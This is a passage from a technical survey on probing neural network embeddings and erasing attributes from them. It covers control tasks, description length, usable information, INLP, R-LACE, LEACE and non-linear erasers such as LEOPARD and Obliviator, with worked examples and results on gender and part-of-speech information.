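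*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses control tasks in this narrower way. Its probes predict whether copying an embedding from a model's written-out reasoning will lead to the right answer. Embeddings from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One control therefore shuffles the labels among embeddings at the same position. The paper measures performance by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing scores 0.5. All 50 real probes beat this control, by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, so they must be using something besides position.

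Sometimes the control gives an odd result. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tests a probe that uses a trained prompt to make the language model itself output the label. The probe scored 74.48% on random part-of-speech labels, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. Judged by this gap, called selectivity, it would be the worst of the probes compared, but another test in the paper had suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption behind control tasks that success on random labels must be due entirely to the probe.

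### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure the effort needed to reach a given accuracy. They imagine that Alice has the embeddings and their labels, Bob has only the embeddings, and Alice wants to send him the labels in as few bits as possible. If a simple rule predicts the labels from the embeddings, she needs few bits.

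In their *online code*, Alice sends the labels in blocks. She sends the first t₁ labels without any prediction, which costs log₂ K bits each if the attribute has K values. Both of them then train the same probe on those labels. If the probe gives the correct next label a probability p, sending it costs −log₂ p bits. After each block they retrain on everything sent so far. The total is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(zᵢ | hᵢ),

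where the sum runs over all later labels and p comes from the most recent probe.

Suppose 1,000 labels of a two-valued attribute are split into blocks of 100, 200 and 700. Encoding the first block takes 100 bits. If one probe gives the correct label a probability of 0.8 in the second block and 0.95 in the third, those blocks take about 64 and 52 bits, for a total of 216. Another probe gives the correct label a probability of only 0.5 in the second block but also reaches 0.95 in the third, so its total is 352. Both probes end up equally accurate, and the difference of 136 bits reflects the extra data the second one needed.

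Their other method, the *variational code*, charges for the probe's weights explicitly:

L = KL(β ‖ α) − E[Σ log₂ p(zᵢ | hᵢ)].

Here α, the prior, is a distribution over possible weights that Alice and Bob agree on before seeing the labels, and β is the distribution after training. The first term is the number of bits needed to move from α to β. The second is the average number of bits needed to encode the labels when the weights come from β.

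Voita and Titov applied both codes to Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech tasks, using an MLP with two hidden layers. The table gives the online code length in thousands of bits.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real labels (%) | Accuracy, random labels (%) | Code, real labels | Code, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word embeddings | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| First | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| Second | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

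For the word embeddings, the probe predicts random labels more accurately than real ones, but it needs a much longer code to do so. Of the ten probe sizes tried on this layer, eight had higher accuracy on the random labels, but all ten had a shorter code for the real ones. The first two layers also ranked consistently above the word embeddings by code length, whereas the layer with the highest accuracy was either the first or the second, depending on the random seed.

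Description length would help with the imaginary Othello probe, which would have a long code because it would need many games to learn the rules. It doesn't require a control task or a search for the right probe size. But it is measured in bits, and no number of bits marks the point at which an attribute counts as stored. The online code also still depends on the type of probe and how it is trained. The variational code depends on the prior, and Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) point out in *Pareto Probing* that one can always choose a prior that favours a particular kind of probe.

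### Accuracy against complexity

*Pareto Probing* instead proposes reporting accuracy and complexity separately. Researchers train many probes, plot each one's accuracy against its complexity, and discard any probe if another is both simpler and more accurate. The remaining probes form the *Pareto frontier*. The area under it, called the hypervolume, summarises how accurately probes can predict the attribute from a representation across all levels of complexity.

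For linear probes with a matrix of weights W, the paper adjusts complexity by minimising

−Σ log p(zᵢ | hᵢ) + λ‖W‖*,

where ‖W‖* is the nuclear norm, the sum of the factors by which W stretches space along its main axes. A larger λ forces a simpler probe. For MLPs, complexity is the accuracy that the same architecture reaches on its own training data after the researchers shuffle the labels.

The experiments show why neither accuracy nor simplicity is enough by itself. Judging only by accuracy leads back to the mutual-information argument. Judging only by simplicity makes one-hot encoding the best representation. It has one coordinate per vocabulary word, set to 1 for the current word and 0 for the rest, and it clearly doesn't contain more linguistic structure than BERT. One-hot encoding does well because the word nearly determines the label in these tasks. A dictionary that returns each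 word's label from the training data gets 86% of English parts of speech right.

The gap appears when the probe has the harder task of recovering a sentence's whole grammatical structure. In English, the hypervolume was 0.57 for BERT, 0.40 for fastText and 0.32 for one-hot encoding. BERT also scored highest in Basque, Finnish and Turkish, but slightly below fastText in Marathi. Probing for an easy attribute can therefore miss a real difference between representations, whichever probe one uses.

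The frontier shows the trade-off between a probe's complexity and its accuracy, but researchers still have to decide how to balance the two. They also have to choose a complexity measure, as Pimentel and colleagues stress, and different measures can rank the same probes differently. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) describe the same problem for interventions that use non-linear maps, and find no principled way to balance a map's complexity against its accuracy.

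### Information that a given probe can use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, change the definition of information so that it includes the probe. Choose a family V of permitted probes, such as all linear ones. Let U_V(Z | H) be the lowest average logarithmic loss that any probe in V can reach when it sees the embedding, and U_V(Z) the lowest it can reach by always making the same guess. The *usable information* is

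I_V(H → Z) = U_V(Z) − U_V(Z | H).

If V contains every possible function, this is ordinary mutual information. In the four-point example, the usable information about gender is one bit for MLPs and zero for linear probes, which can't beat a constant guess. Under logarithmic loss, zero usable information for linear probes is the same as linear guardedness.

Unlike mutual information, usable information can increase through computation. In an example from Xu and colleagues, an encrypted message in principle contains as much information as the plain text, but a reader with ordinary abilities can use it only after somebody has decrypted it. Likewise, an attribute may be present in a network's input but become usable only after the layers have processed it. This answers the mutual-information argument, because layers that contain the same information can still differ in how much of it a linear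 probe can use.

The definition also quantifies the cost of strong probes. With n examples, and with probability at least 1 − 2δ, the estimate of usable information is off by no more than

4Rₙ + 2B √(2 ln(1/δ) / n).

B limits how extreme the log-probabilities can be. Rₙ, the Rademacher complexity, measures how well the family V can fit random noise on n examples. A richer family has a larger Rₙ, so it needs more data for the same precision. For the linear family that Xu and colleagues work through, the bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many examples.

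The researcher still has to choose V, but can now choose it to suit a purpose. Linear probes are appropriate for finding out what a single neuron in the next layer could read, because a neuron starts by computing a weighted sum of its inputs. An MLP probe as wide as the next layer's MLP is a reasonable way to approximate what that whole layer could read. An auditor who wants to be sure that nobody can recover gender needs the strongest probes that anyone might train, even if those probes do some of the computation themselves.

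*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) extends the definition to usable information beyond what some other variable provides. In the biographies, this could separate gender cues that only reflect a person's occupation from those that reveal more about gender than the occupation does.

### Untrained networks as a baseline

A simpler check is to run the same probe on a network with random weights. *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* (Zhang and Bowman, 2018) is an early example. As Hewitt and Liang summarise it, probes predicted parts of speech almost as accurately from an untrained recurrent network as from trained ones. The trained networks did clearly better only when the probe had less training data. Probes also identified neighbouring words most easily from the untrained network, which had mixed its inputs without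 organising them.

Hewitt and Liang's own figures are similar. A linear probe for parts of speech reached 96.3% accuracy with an untrained network on top of ELMo's word embeddings, and 96.6% with ELMo's second layer. Training seems to have added almost nothing to accuracy, but selectivity was 20.6 for the untrained network and 31.4 for the trained layer, so the probe on the trained layer relied less on recognising words. For dependencies, accuracy also differed clearly, at 79.9% for the untrained network and 89.7% for ELMo's first layer.

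Voita and Titov found that description length separates trained from untrained networks better than accuracy does. When they used random weights in ELMo above the word embeddings, part-of-speech accuracy fell only from 97.8% to 95.7%, but description length, measured with an online code, grew from 192,000 to 294,000 bits.

If the same probe and data are used for both networks, this baseline shows how much of the probe's success depends on training. It doesn't show that the trained network encodes the attribute in a form its later layers can use. Training might only have better preserved the information from which the probe works out the attribute, as it does with the untrained network.

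### Linear and non-linear probes on current models

In recent studies of language models, non-linear probes have usually done little better than linear ones. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) compared logistic regression with an MLP of 256 hidden units for detecting hallucinations in three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, on three datasets each. Both had an average AUROC of 0.952, and they never differed by more than 0.002, even though the MLP has over a million weights for Llama 3.1 8B, whose embeddings have 4,096 coordinates. However, the linear probe's score was already so high that there was little room for improvement.

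Non-linear encoding is more plausible in medical question answering. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026), an MLP probe with 128 hidden units had an AUROC for truthfulness 0.037 higher than a linear probe's on facts that neither had seen in training. An earlier version of the evaluation, with 1,000 variants of the questions in each style other than textbook prose, gives results by style. Averaged over four models, the AUROC rose from 0.780 with the linear probe to 0.807 with the MLP for textbook wording, from 0.704 to 0.743 for clinical notes, and from 0.755 to 0.766 for patients' wording. The two probes' confidence intervals overlapped in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and style. A small part of the encoding may be non-linear, but the linear probe finds most of what the MLP does.

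*Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA* (2025) reports a similar result for a robot-control model that turns images and instructions into movements. Linear probes predicted changes in the robot's surroundings better than MLPs in 42 of 48 comparisons. Most of the differences were within the margin of error, but at the 95% level the linear probe was significantly better in 13 comparisons and the MLP in none. An MLP can at least approximate any linear rule, so if it does worse, the cause is its training or the amount of data. Its worse performance therefore can't rule out a non-linear encoding.

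*LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) reports the clearest exception. It uses probes on a model's embeddings, taken before the model starts to answer, to predict whether the model will succeed. Under standard settings, MLP probes did little or no better than linear ones. But on GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, the MLP reached an AUROC of 0.76 at the high reasoning setting, compared with 0.64 for the linear probe. The paper suggests that extended reasoning moves the signal into a non-linear form. That may be right, but the MLP could also be combining separate clues about a question's difficulty. When the probes had to predict the model's exact success rate, the MLP's performance fell more than the linear probe's at high reasoning, which makes a simple change of encoding less likely.

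An MLP can do much worse than a linear probe when the dataset is small or uneven. *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (2026) looked for signs of hallucination in Hindi, English and Hinglish, a mixture of the two. The MLP rarely did much better than the linear probe, and for Mistral it did far worse on Hindi and Hinglish when both probes read the end of the prompt. The paper suggests that the MLP probably overfit because one of the two classes had few examples.

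A change in the data can have the same effect. The probes in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) predict whether an answer comes from the prompt or from what the model learned in training. When the researchers took questions from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, and added decoy copies of the answer, every probe got worse. The linear probe stayed well above chance, but an MLP with 64 hidden units fell to 54.1% accuracy, close to chance. The MLP had apparently learned to detect whether a name was repeated, which is no longer a reliable sign of the answer's source once decoys are added.

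## Why does removing the linear part leave an attribute readable?

On unaltered embeddings, non-linear probes have usually been only slightly more accurate than linear ones, but the gap can become much larger once the information a linear probe uses is removed. In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) found that a linear classifier could use GloVe word vectors to separate male-biased from female-biased words with 100% accuracy. After they removed the linearly readable gender information, the linear classifier scored 49.3%, but a small MLP trained on the altered vectors still scored 85.0%.

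### Repeated projection

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) repeats the subtraction used in amnesic probing, each time training a new linear probe on what remains of the embeddings. It stops when new probes do no better than guessing. For a two-valued attribute, each round removes one dimension.

One round is often not enough, because the direction that a probe reads can differ from the direction in which the class averages differ. Suppose that z is +1 for women and −1 for men, that a is +1 for nurses and −1 for surgeons, and that the two are independent. Let the embedding be

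h = (a, a + z).

The best linear probe subtracts the first coordinate from the second, which gives exactly z, so w = (−1, 1). Subtracting the component along w leaves (a + z/2, a + z/2). The women's embeddings now average (0.5, 0.5) and the men's (−0.5, −0.5), so a linear probe can still predict gender better than a constant guess. A second round deletes the only remaining direction and leaves (0, 0), which removes both gender and occupation.

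Real embeddings have far more dimensions, but removing some of them can still make other predictions noticeably less accurate. When Ravfogel and colleagues used 300 linear classifiers to remove gender from BERT embeddings of biographies, the accuracy of occupation predictions fell from 80.9% to 75.2%.

*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) proposes subtracting each embedding's component along the difference between the two class averages, just once. On word vectors, this hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and changed fewer of the words' nearest neighbours. In the example, the class averages are (0, 1) and (0, −1), so the subtraction leaves (a, 0), which preserves the occupation.

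### A game between a probe and a projection

R-LACE, which Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, introduced, treats erasure as a game. One player adjusts a probe's weights w to lower its loss. The other chooses a projection P, which deletes a fixed number of dimensions, to raise that loss:

min over w, max over P of Σ ℓ(zᵢ, w·Phᵢ).

INLP solves only the first player's problem, then deletes the direction it finds. R-LACE searches for a deletion that leaves no good probe. The search is hard because the average of two projections is generally not a projection, so the set of allowed choices is not convex. R-LACE therefore allows such averages during the search. It alternates small steps for w and P, moving P back into the enlarged set after each step, and ends with a matrix close to a true projection.

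The table compares the two methods on BERT embeddings of biographies, where always guessing the more common gender is right 53.5% of the time.

| Erasure | Dimensions removed | Gender accuracy (%) | Occupation accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 99.3 | 79.1 |
| INLP | 1 | 99.0 | 79.1 |
| INLP | 100 | 53.2 | 71.9 |
| R-LACE | 1 | 52.5 | 78.9 |

A single dimension was enough, so most of INLP's damage to the occupation predictions was avoidable.

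### The equal-means theorem

LEACE relies on the theorem from the first section that linear guardedness holds exactly when all classes have the same mean embedding, so it needs neither repeated rounds nor a game. Both directions of the theorem have short proofs.

If the class means are equal, the convexity argument for the four points generalizes through Jensen's inequality. Any linear probe has the same average score, w·(class mean) + b, in every class, so a probe that always outputs that score does at least as well.

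For the other direction, suppose that no linear probe beats the best constant guess under logarithmic loss. Let z be 1 for one class and 0 for the other, and let π be the share of embeddings with z = 1. The best constant guess gives z = 1 a probability of π. Since no small change to the weights lowers the loss, its slope there must be zero:

E[(π − z)h] = π(E[h] − E[h | z = 1]) = 0.

Both classes thus have the same mean as all the embeddings together. Apart from its sign, this slope is also the covariance vector c between the embedding and the attribute. *LEACE* shows that a linear map achieves linear guardedness exactly when it sends c to zero.

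Many maps do that, and LEACE is the one that changes the embeddings least, measured by average squared distance. With a two-valued attribute, mean embedding μ and an invertible covariance matrix Σ, it is

r(h) = h − c [c·Σ⁻¹(h − μ)] / [c·Σ⁻¹c].

The general version is

r(h) = h − W⁺PW(h − μ).

Here W whitens the embeddings, meaning it removes correlations between coordinates and gives every direction the same variance. P then picks out the directions in which the whitened embeddings vary with the attribute, and W⁺ undoes the whitening.

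In the two-valued formula, the fraction is, up to scale, the output of the linear probe that least-squares regression would find. LEACE multiplies c by this output and subtracts the result from the embedding, whereas INLP subtracts along the probe's own direction. In the example, c is (0, 1) and the output is z, so LEACE returns (a, a + z − z) = (a, a).

| Method | Embedding after erasure | Average squared change |
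|---|---|---|
| INLP, two rounds | (0, 0) | 3 |
| One subtraction along the difference in means | (a, 0) | 2 |
| LEACE | (a, a) | 1 |

For an attribute with K values, LEACE removes at most K − 1 dimensions. *LEACE* tested this on BERT with 18 part-of-speech labels. The method removed 17 dimensions. INLP removed 360 over 20 rounds, and a linear probe still scored above the majority-class baseline.

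The guarantee covers the data from which LEACE estimated the means and covariances. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that the guarantee doesn't automatically extend to new data. It also notes that a logistic regression fully trained on the estimation data has to score an AUROC of exactly 0.5, so an auditor learns nothing from this check.

### Two classes that differ only in spread

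In the example above, gender only shifts the embedding, so LEACE removes the gender information completely. Now suppose gender changes only the embedding's spread. The embedding has one coordinate, x, and the two classes are equally common. In the first class, x follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, written N(0, 1), and in the second it follows N(0, 9). The means are equal, so c is zero and LEACE leaves the embedding unchanged.

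The best possible probe picks whichever class has the higher density at x. The two densities are equal when

exp(−x²/2) = (1/3) exp(−x²/18),

which gives x² = (9/4) ln 3, or |x| ≈ 1.57. Values further from zero are more likely to come from the second class.

| Rule for predicting the second class | Correct in first class | Correct in second class | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| \|x\| > 1.57 | 88% | 60% | 74% |
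| x > 1.57 | 94% | 30% | 62% |
| Never | 100% | 0% | 50% |

The first rule is non-linear, but an MLP can compute |x| with two hidden units, as in the four-point example.

The second rule also beats a constant guess with a single cut, as the three-out-of-four cut did in the first section. The theorem allows this because it covers convex losses, not raw accuracy. Logistic regression still sets its weight to zero, because the loss from members of the second class at, say, x = −5 cancels any gain from those at x = 5. An auditor who searched directly for the most accurate cut would get 62% accuracy.

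To make this attribute unreadable, an eraser would also have to equalise the classes' variances. More generally, it would have to match their whole distributions. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) attempt this in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*.

### Equal on average, different within each group

Matching the overall means can also leave linear differences inside smaller groups. Suppose half the biographies describe nurses and half describe surgeons, 80% of the nurses are women, and 80% of the surgeons are men. The embedding again has one coordinate, x.

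| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Nurses | x = −0.4 (40% of all biographies) | x = −1.6 (10%) |
| Surgeons | x = 1.6 (10%) | x = 0.4 (40%) |

The women's average is 0.8 × (−0.4) + 0.2 × 1.6 = 0, and the men's is also 0, so LEACE again changes nothing. But someone who knows the occupation can read gender perfectly from x, using a cutoff of −1 for nurses and 1 for surgeons. Even without knowing the occupation, they can guess "woman" whenever x is negative and be right 80% of the time, because a negative x identifies the nurses.

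He and colleagues distinguish these two sources of leakage. The 80% is what anyone could infer from the occupation alone, while the perfect separation within each occupation is extra information that the embedding provides. The difference matters in their medical case study, where they used LEACE to remove signs of a chest tube from embeddings of chest X-rays intended for diagnosing a collapsed lung. An attack on all the erased embeddings did worse than guessing from the diagnosis alone, but probes could still detect the tube among patients with the same diagnosis.

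*Null It Out* anticipated the problem. To erase gender from biographies, its INLP procedure trains each round's probe on biographies from a single, randomly chosen occupation, so that the deletions also reduce gender differences within occupations.

### Early evidence of recovery

Researchers saw attributes survive erasure before they had the equal-means theorem. In adversarial training, an early erasure method, a network learns its main task while also learning to prevent a probe from reading the attribute. According to *Null It Out*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) used this method to remove demographic information from text embeddings. Even when the attribute seemed protected, new classifiers with the same design as the probe could often recover it.

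In a more extreme case from the R-LACE experiments, Ravfogel and colleagues trained BERT to predict occupations while preventing a probe from predicting gender. By the end of training, that probe's accuracy was close to chance, but new probes predicted gender with over 99% accuracy, whether the original probe was linear or an MLP. BERT had learned only to make one particular probe fail.

Another early approach subtracted a gender direction, such as the difference between "he" and "she", from word vectors. In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) tested two debiasing methods and found that they mostly hid the bias. Words with similar gender associations still clustered together, and the distances between supposedly neutral words were enough to recover the associations.

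INLP broke up these clusters but left much of the local structure. After 35 rounds on GloVe, clustering the words into two groups no longer separated them by gender. But a profession's original gender bias still correlated at 0.734 with the share of originally biased words among its 100 nearest neighbours, down from 0.852 before erasure. Ravfogel and colleagues note that this correlation need not reflect bias in the word itself, since "chemist" may remain close to other scientific words that were originally male-biased.

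The MLP's 85.0% accuracy on these vectors is the clearest early sign that non-linear information remains. A second non-linear classifier, an RBF-SVM, which compares words by distance, did no better than chance on the same vectors, so one non-linear probe can miss information that another detects. After R-LACE removed a single dimension from GloVe, both kinds of classifier predicted gender with over 90% accuracy. INLP may have left less to recover because it deleted many more dimensions, including some that non-linear probes would have used.

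These word labels also came from a direction, because Ravfogel and colleagues classed each word as male-biased or female-biased by its position along the line from "she" to "he". The attribute was therefore linearly encoded by construction. Probes could still recover it after linear erasure because the words' other coordinates carried related information.

### Later layers can read what linear probes can't

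Because of these results, the R-LACE paper recommends passing erased embeddings only to linear classifiers, such as a network's last layer. Earlier in a network, the next layer is non-linear and could still extract the attribute.

In the two-variance example, if the next layer has two hidden units that together compute |x|, its average output is about 0.80 for the first class and 2.39 for the second. The class means now differ, so a linear probe on that layer can predict the attribute, even though the means were equal one layer earlier and LEACE had nothing to remove.

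*LEACE* tries to prevent this by erasing the attribute at every layer, a procedure it calls concept scrubbing. It fits LEACE to the embeddings at the first layer, passes the erased embeddings to the next layer, and fits LEACE again there, repeating this through the network. It works in sequence because erasure at one layer changes the embeddings at all later ones. Erasers that were all fitted on the unaltered network and then applied together could therefore leave some of the attribute behind.

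The paper scrubbed part-of-speech information from several language models and measured how well they predicted text, in bits per byte (lower is better). SAL, an older method, deletes the same covariance directions but does not adjust for correlations between features.

| Condition | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 30B | Pythia 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Random directions | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
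| LEACE at every layer | 1.73 | 1.96 | 3.20 |
| SAL at every layer | 3.24 | 3.16 | 4.69 |
| Guessing from token frequencies alone | 2.90 | 2.90 | 2.66 |

The models depend on the deleted directions, since deleting the same number of random ones does almost no harm. *LEACE* concludes that the models rely heavily on linearly encoded parts of speech. The size of the effect is harder to interpret because part of the damage comes from the removal method. SAL and LEACE target the same linear information, yet SAL does much more damage. After scrubbing with LEACE, Pythia 12B predicts text worse than a model that ignores context. This suggests that scrubbing removed parts of speech and also left embeddings that the model's layers could not process properly.

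Scrubbing also leaves each transformer block (attention plus an MLP) able to use the attribute internally. It acts on the block's input, but the block can still compute something like |x| from that input and use it immediately. The next erasure removes any difference in means from the block's output, but it can't undo a computation that has already used the attribute. *LEACE* leaves open whether a network trained under such erasure would learn to encode the attribute entirely non-linearly.

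The same possibility makes erasure at a single layer harder to interpret. When *LEACE* removed parts of speech from one BERT layer at a time, the effect on word prediction was mild up to layer 8 and largest at layer 11. *LEACE* infers that parts of speech affect the output mainly around layer 11. But after an early erasure, BERT has several more layers that could reconstruct the information from its non-linear traces, so the early layers may matter more than the experiment suggests.

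### Classifiers with more than two outputs

Even after the linear part of an attribute is removed from embeddings, a linear classifier trained on them can reveal the attribute through its predictions. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022) studied classifiers trained for another task in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, such as predicting sentiment from embeddings after the linear part of gender is removed.

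When a linear classifier chooses between two possible answers, its answers provably reveal no more about the attribute than linear probes can already read from the embeddings. The proof requires guardedness to hold for probes that report only which side of a linear boundary an embedding falls on. The classifier's answer gives the same kind of information, so guessing an attribute such as gender from that answer is equivalent to using the classifier's boundary as a gender probe.

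LEACE doesn't guarantee this condition, because it only rules out gains under convex losses. In the nurse and surgeon example, a classifier with a threshold at x = 0 predicts every occupation correctly, and gender can be guessed correctly from its predictions 80% of the time.

With more than two possible answers, the protection can fail completely. The counterexample that Ravfogel and colleagues give has the same pattern as the four-point example, with women at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and men at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The two genders have the same mean. Suppose that each point also has its own occupation, and that a softmax classifier uses three times each point's coordinates as the weights for its occupation. For an embedding at (1, 1), the four scores are 6, 0, 0 and −6, so the softmax gives the correct occupation a probability of

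e⁶ / (e⁶ + 1 + 1 + e⁻⁶) ≈ 0.995.

The predicted occupation then determines the gender. Each score is a weighted sum of coordinates, so its average is the same for women and men, but the softmax exponentiates the scores, which makes the average probabilities differ. Adding the probabilities of the two occupations held by women and subtracting those of the two held by men gives a value close to 1 for women and −1 for men.

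Ravfogel and colleagues prove a more general version. If flat boundaries divide the embeddings into regions that each contain only one value of the attribute, some softmax classifier with enough classes reveals almost all the information about the attribute. The example has many fewer classes than the biographies, which have 28 occupations, or a language model's last layer, which has one class for every token in the vocabulary. The theorem shows that such a classifier exists, but not that training on an ordinary task would produce one.

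An experiment in *LEACE* suggests that ordinary training can restore some of the gender bias that erasure removes. For each occupation, the paper compared the shares of men and women in that occupation whom a classifier identified correctly. Across occupations, LEACE reduced the gap between these shares from 0.198 to 0.084. Retraining the classifier on the erased embeddings raised its accuracy from 77.3% to 78.1%, but also raised the gap to 0.158. The softmax could have caused this increase, as could gender differences within occupations, which LEACE does not remove.

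## Which methods remove non-linearly encoded attributes, and how well?

LEACE equalises only the class means, but hiding an attribute from every possible probe requires matching the classes' whole distributions. Newer methods are designed to do this, or as much of it as they can measure.

### Erasing linearly in a richer space

One idea is to add extra coordinates for the combinations a probe might use, and then erase linearly. In the four-point example, where x₁x₂ is 1 for women and −1 for men, both groups have mean (0, 0), so LEACE changes nothing. With x₁x₂ as a third coordinate, the women's mean becomes (0, 0, 1) and the men's (0, 0, −1). LEACE now sets the third coordinate to its overall average of 0, which leaves (x₁, x₂, 0).

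A kernel makes this practical when there are too many combinations to list. It is a function k(x, y) that measures how similar two embeddings are, and it equals the dot product of their counterparts in a larger space. For two coordinates, (x·y)² is the dot product of (x₁², √2 x₁x₂, x₂²) with the same expression for y. The Gaussian kernel,

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²),

corresponds to infinitely many coordinates, and σ sets how close two embeddings must be to count as similar. In *Adversarial Concept Erasure in Kernel Space* (2022), Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues extended R-LACE to kernel spaces. A method called kSAL does the same for SAL.

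*Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) objects that these methods protect only against linear probes in the chosen space, so someone can still recover the attribute by applying another non-linear function to what is left. For example, no linear probe can predict gender from (x₁, x₂, 0), but an MLP can by recomputing x₁x₂.

Protection against one kernel also fails to carry over to others. Suppose an embedding has one coordinate, x. In class A, x is −1 or 1, equally often. In class B, x is 0 three-quarters of the time and otherwise −2 or 2, equally often. In both classes, x averages 0 and x² averages 1, so an eraser that uses only x and x² has nothing to remove. But x⁴ averages 1 in class A and 4 in class B, so a kernel that includes fourth powers detects the difference. A non-linear probe can identify the class perfectly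 by checking whether x is 1 or −1.

### Matching the spread

Some methods equalise the classes' covariances as well as their means. Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues proposed one in 2024 that shifts and stretches one class until its mean and covariance match the other's. For the earlier classes N(0, 1) and N(0, 9), dividing every embedding in the second by 3 makes the two distributions identical, so no probe can tell them apart. For classes that are not Gaussian, equal means and covariances stop only probes that use coordinates and products of pairs of coordinates. Classes A and B above would still be separable.

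Mean and covariance matching applies a map to the embeddings of one class, so it requires knowing which embeddings belong to that class. The map is also invertible, so someone who knows it may be able to undo it. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* tested this on embeddings of toxic and non-toxic prompts in Qwen2.5-7B, an open language model. New probes detected toxicity with 86.8% accuracy in the original embeddings and 71.3% after matching. The topic of the prompt alone predicts toxicity with 71.4% accuracy, so the erasure looked almost perfect. But accuracy rose to 84.9% after the researchers applied the map's inverse.

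*MANCE* (Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, 2026) deletes directions instead. Its covariance stage, CovMatch, runs after LEACE. It computes the difference between the two classes' covariance matrices, Σ₊ − Σ₋, and finds the two eigenvectors whose eigenvalues are largest in absolute value. The spread of the two classes differs strongly along these directions, and CovMatch removes both from every embedding.

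Deleting such directions can remove more information than necessary. In the four-point example, the difference between the covariance matrices has zeros on the diagonal and 2s elsewhere. Its eigenvectors point along (1, 1) and (1, −1). Deleting both leaves nothing. Deleting only (1, 1) puts the women at the centre and the men on either side, so an MLP can still separate them. Deleting x₂ instead, which is not an eigenvector, hides gender completely and keeps x₁. Losing two dimensions matters much less in embeddings with thousands of them. CovMatch also takes only seconds.

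### Matching whole distributions

Saillenfest and Lemberger go beyond means and covariances. Their method, LEOPARD, searches for a projection after which the classes have the same distribution. It measures the remaining difference with the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, which compares average similarities:

MMD² = (average within class A) + (average within class B) − 2 × (average between A and B).

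With a Gaussian kernel, this is zero only if the distributions are identical. For classes A and B above, with σ = 1, the average similarity is 0.568 within A, 0.645 within B and 0.532 between them. MMD² is therefore about 0.148, even though the means and variances are equal.

The projection has the form P = UUᵀ, where the r columns of U should be perpendicular and of length 1. Gradient descent adjusts U to minimise

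MMD² + γ‖UᵀU − I‖²,

where the second term penalises columns that break this rule. LEOPARD then replaces the result with the nearest true projection. A smaller r deletes more dimensions, which usually hides more of the attribute and loses more of everything else. For an attribute with more than two values, the loss adds up MMD² over all pairs of values.

A low MMD on a sample does not guarantee that the class means are exactly equal, so a linear probe might still detect the attribute. Saillenfest and Lemberger therefore propose a cascaded version that first applies a form of LEACE and then runs LEOPARD on the remaining dimensions. The first step makes the class means equal, and they stay equal under any later projection, so the embeddings remain linearly guarded on the data used to fit the method.

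They chose a linear map because a projection can't be undone, whereas two earlier non-linear erasers, FaRM and KRaM, learn functions that are invertible, or nearly so. They also worry that a flexible non-linear function could damage unrelated information. Using a projection assumes that all information about the attribute lies in a subspace that can be deleted without losing too much else. This holds in the four-point example, where deleting x₂ is enough. It fails if one class lies evenly on a sphere of radius 1 and the other on a sphere of radius 3. The classes then differ in spread along every direction, so a projection has to delete everything. A non-linear map could divide each embedding by its length, which removes the attribute and keeps the direction.

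### HSIC and Obliviator

The Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, HSIC, measures dependence between two variables of any kind. For n examples, let K be the matrix of similarities between their embeddings and L the matrix of similarities between their attribute values. For gender, an entry of L can be 1 if two people have the same gender and 0 if not. Then

HSIC = trace(K J L J) / n²,

where J = I − (1/n)11ᵀ subtracts the row and column averages. If both genders are equally common, the entries of JLJ are +½ for pairs of the same gender and −½ for other pairs. HSIC is then half the sum of same-gender similarities minus half the sum of the others, divided by n².

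With the Gaussian kernel exp(−‖x − y‖²/4), each embedding in the four-point example has similarity 1 with itself, 0.135 with the other embedding of the same gender, and 0.368 with each of the two embeddings of the other gender. The same-gender entries add up to 4 × 1 + 4 × 0.135 = 4.54, and the different-gender entries add up to 8 × 0.368 = 2.94. HSIC is therefore (4.54 − 2.94) / 32, or about 0.05. With the plain dot product as the kernel, both sums are zero, and so is HSIC. If we keep only x₁, HSIC is zero with the Gaussian kernel too.

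With kernels like the Gaussian, HSIC is zero only when the two variables are independent. For an attribute with two values and the 0-or-1 similarity above, HSIC equals MMD² times a constant (one-eighth if the values are equally common). Density matching and HSIC erasers therefore have the same goal for gender, but they differ in the maps they allow and in how they protect other information.

Obliviator, the method of Akbari and colleagues, allows a neural network to transform the embeddings and repeats two steps.

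In each round, it trains an encoder that turns the current embedding Xᵢ into a new one, E, by minimising

HSIC(E, A) − τ₀ HSIC(E, X) − τᵢ HSIC(E, Xᵢ) − τ_y HSIC(E, Y).

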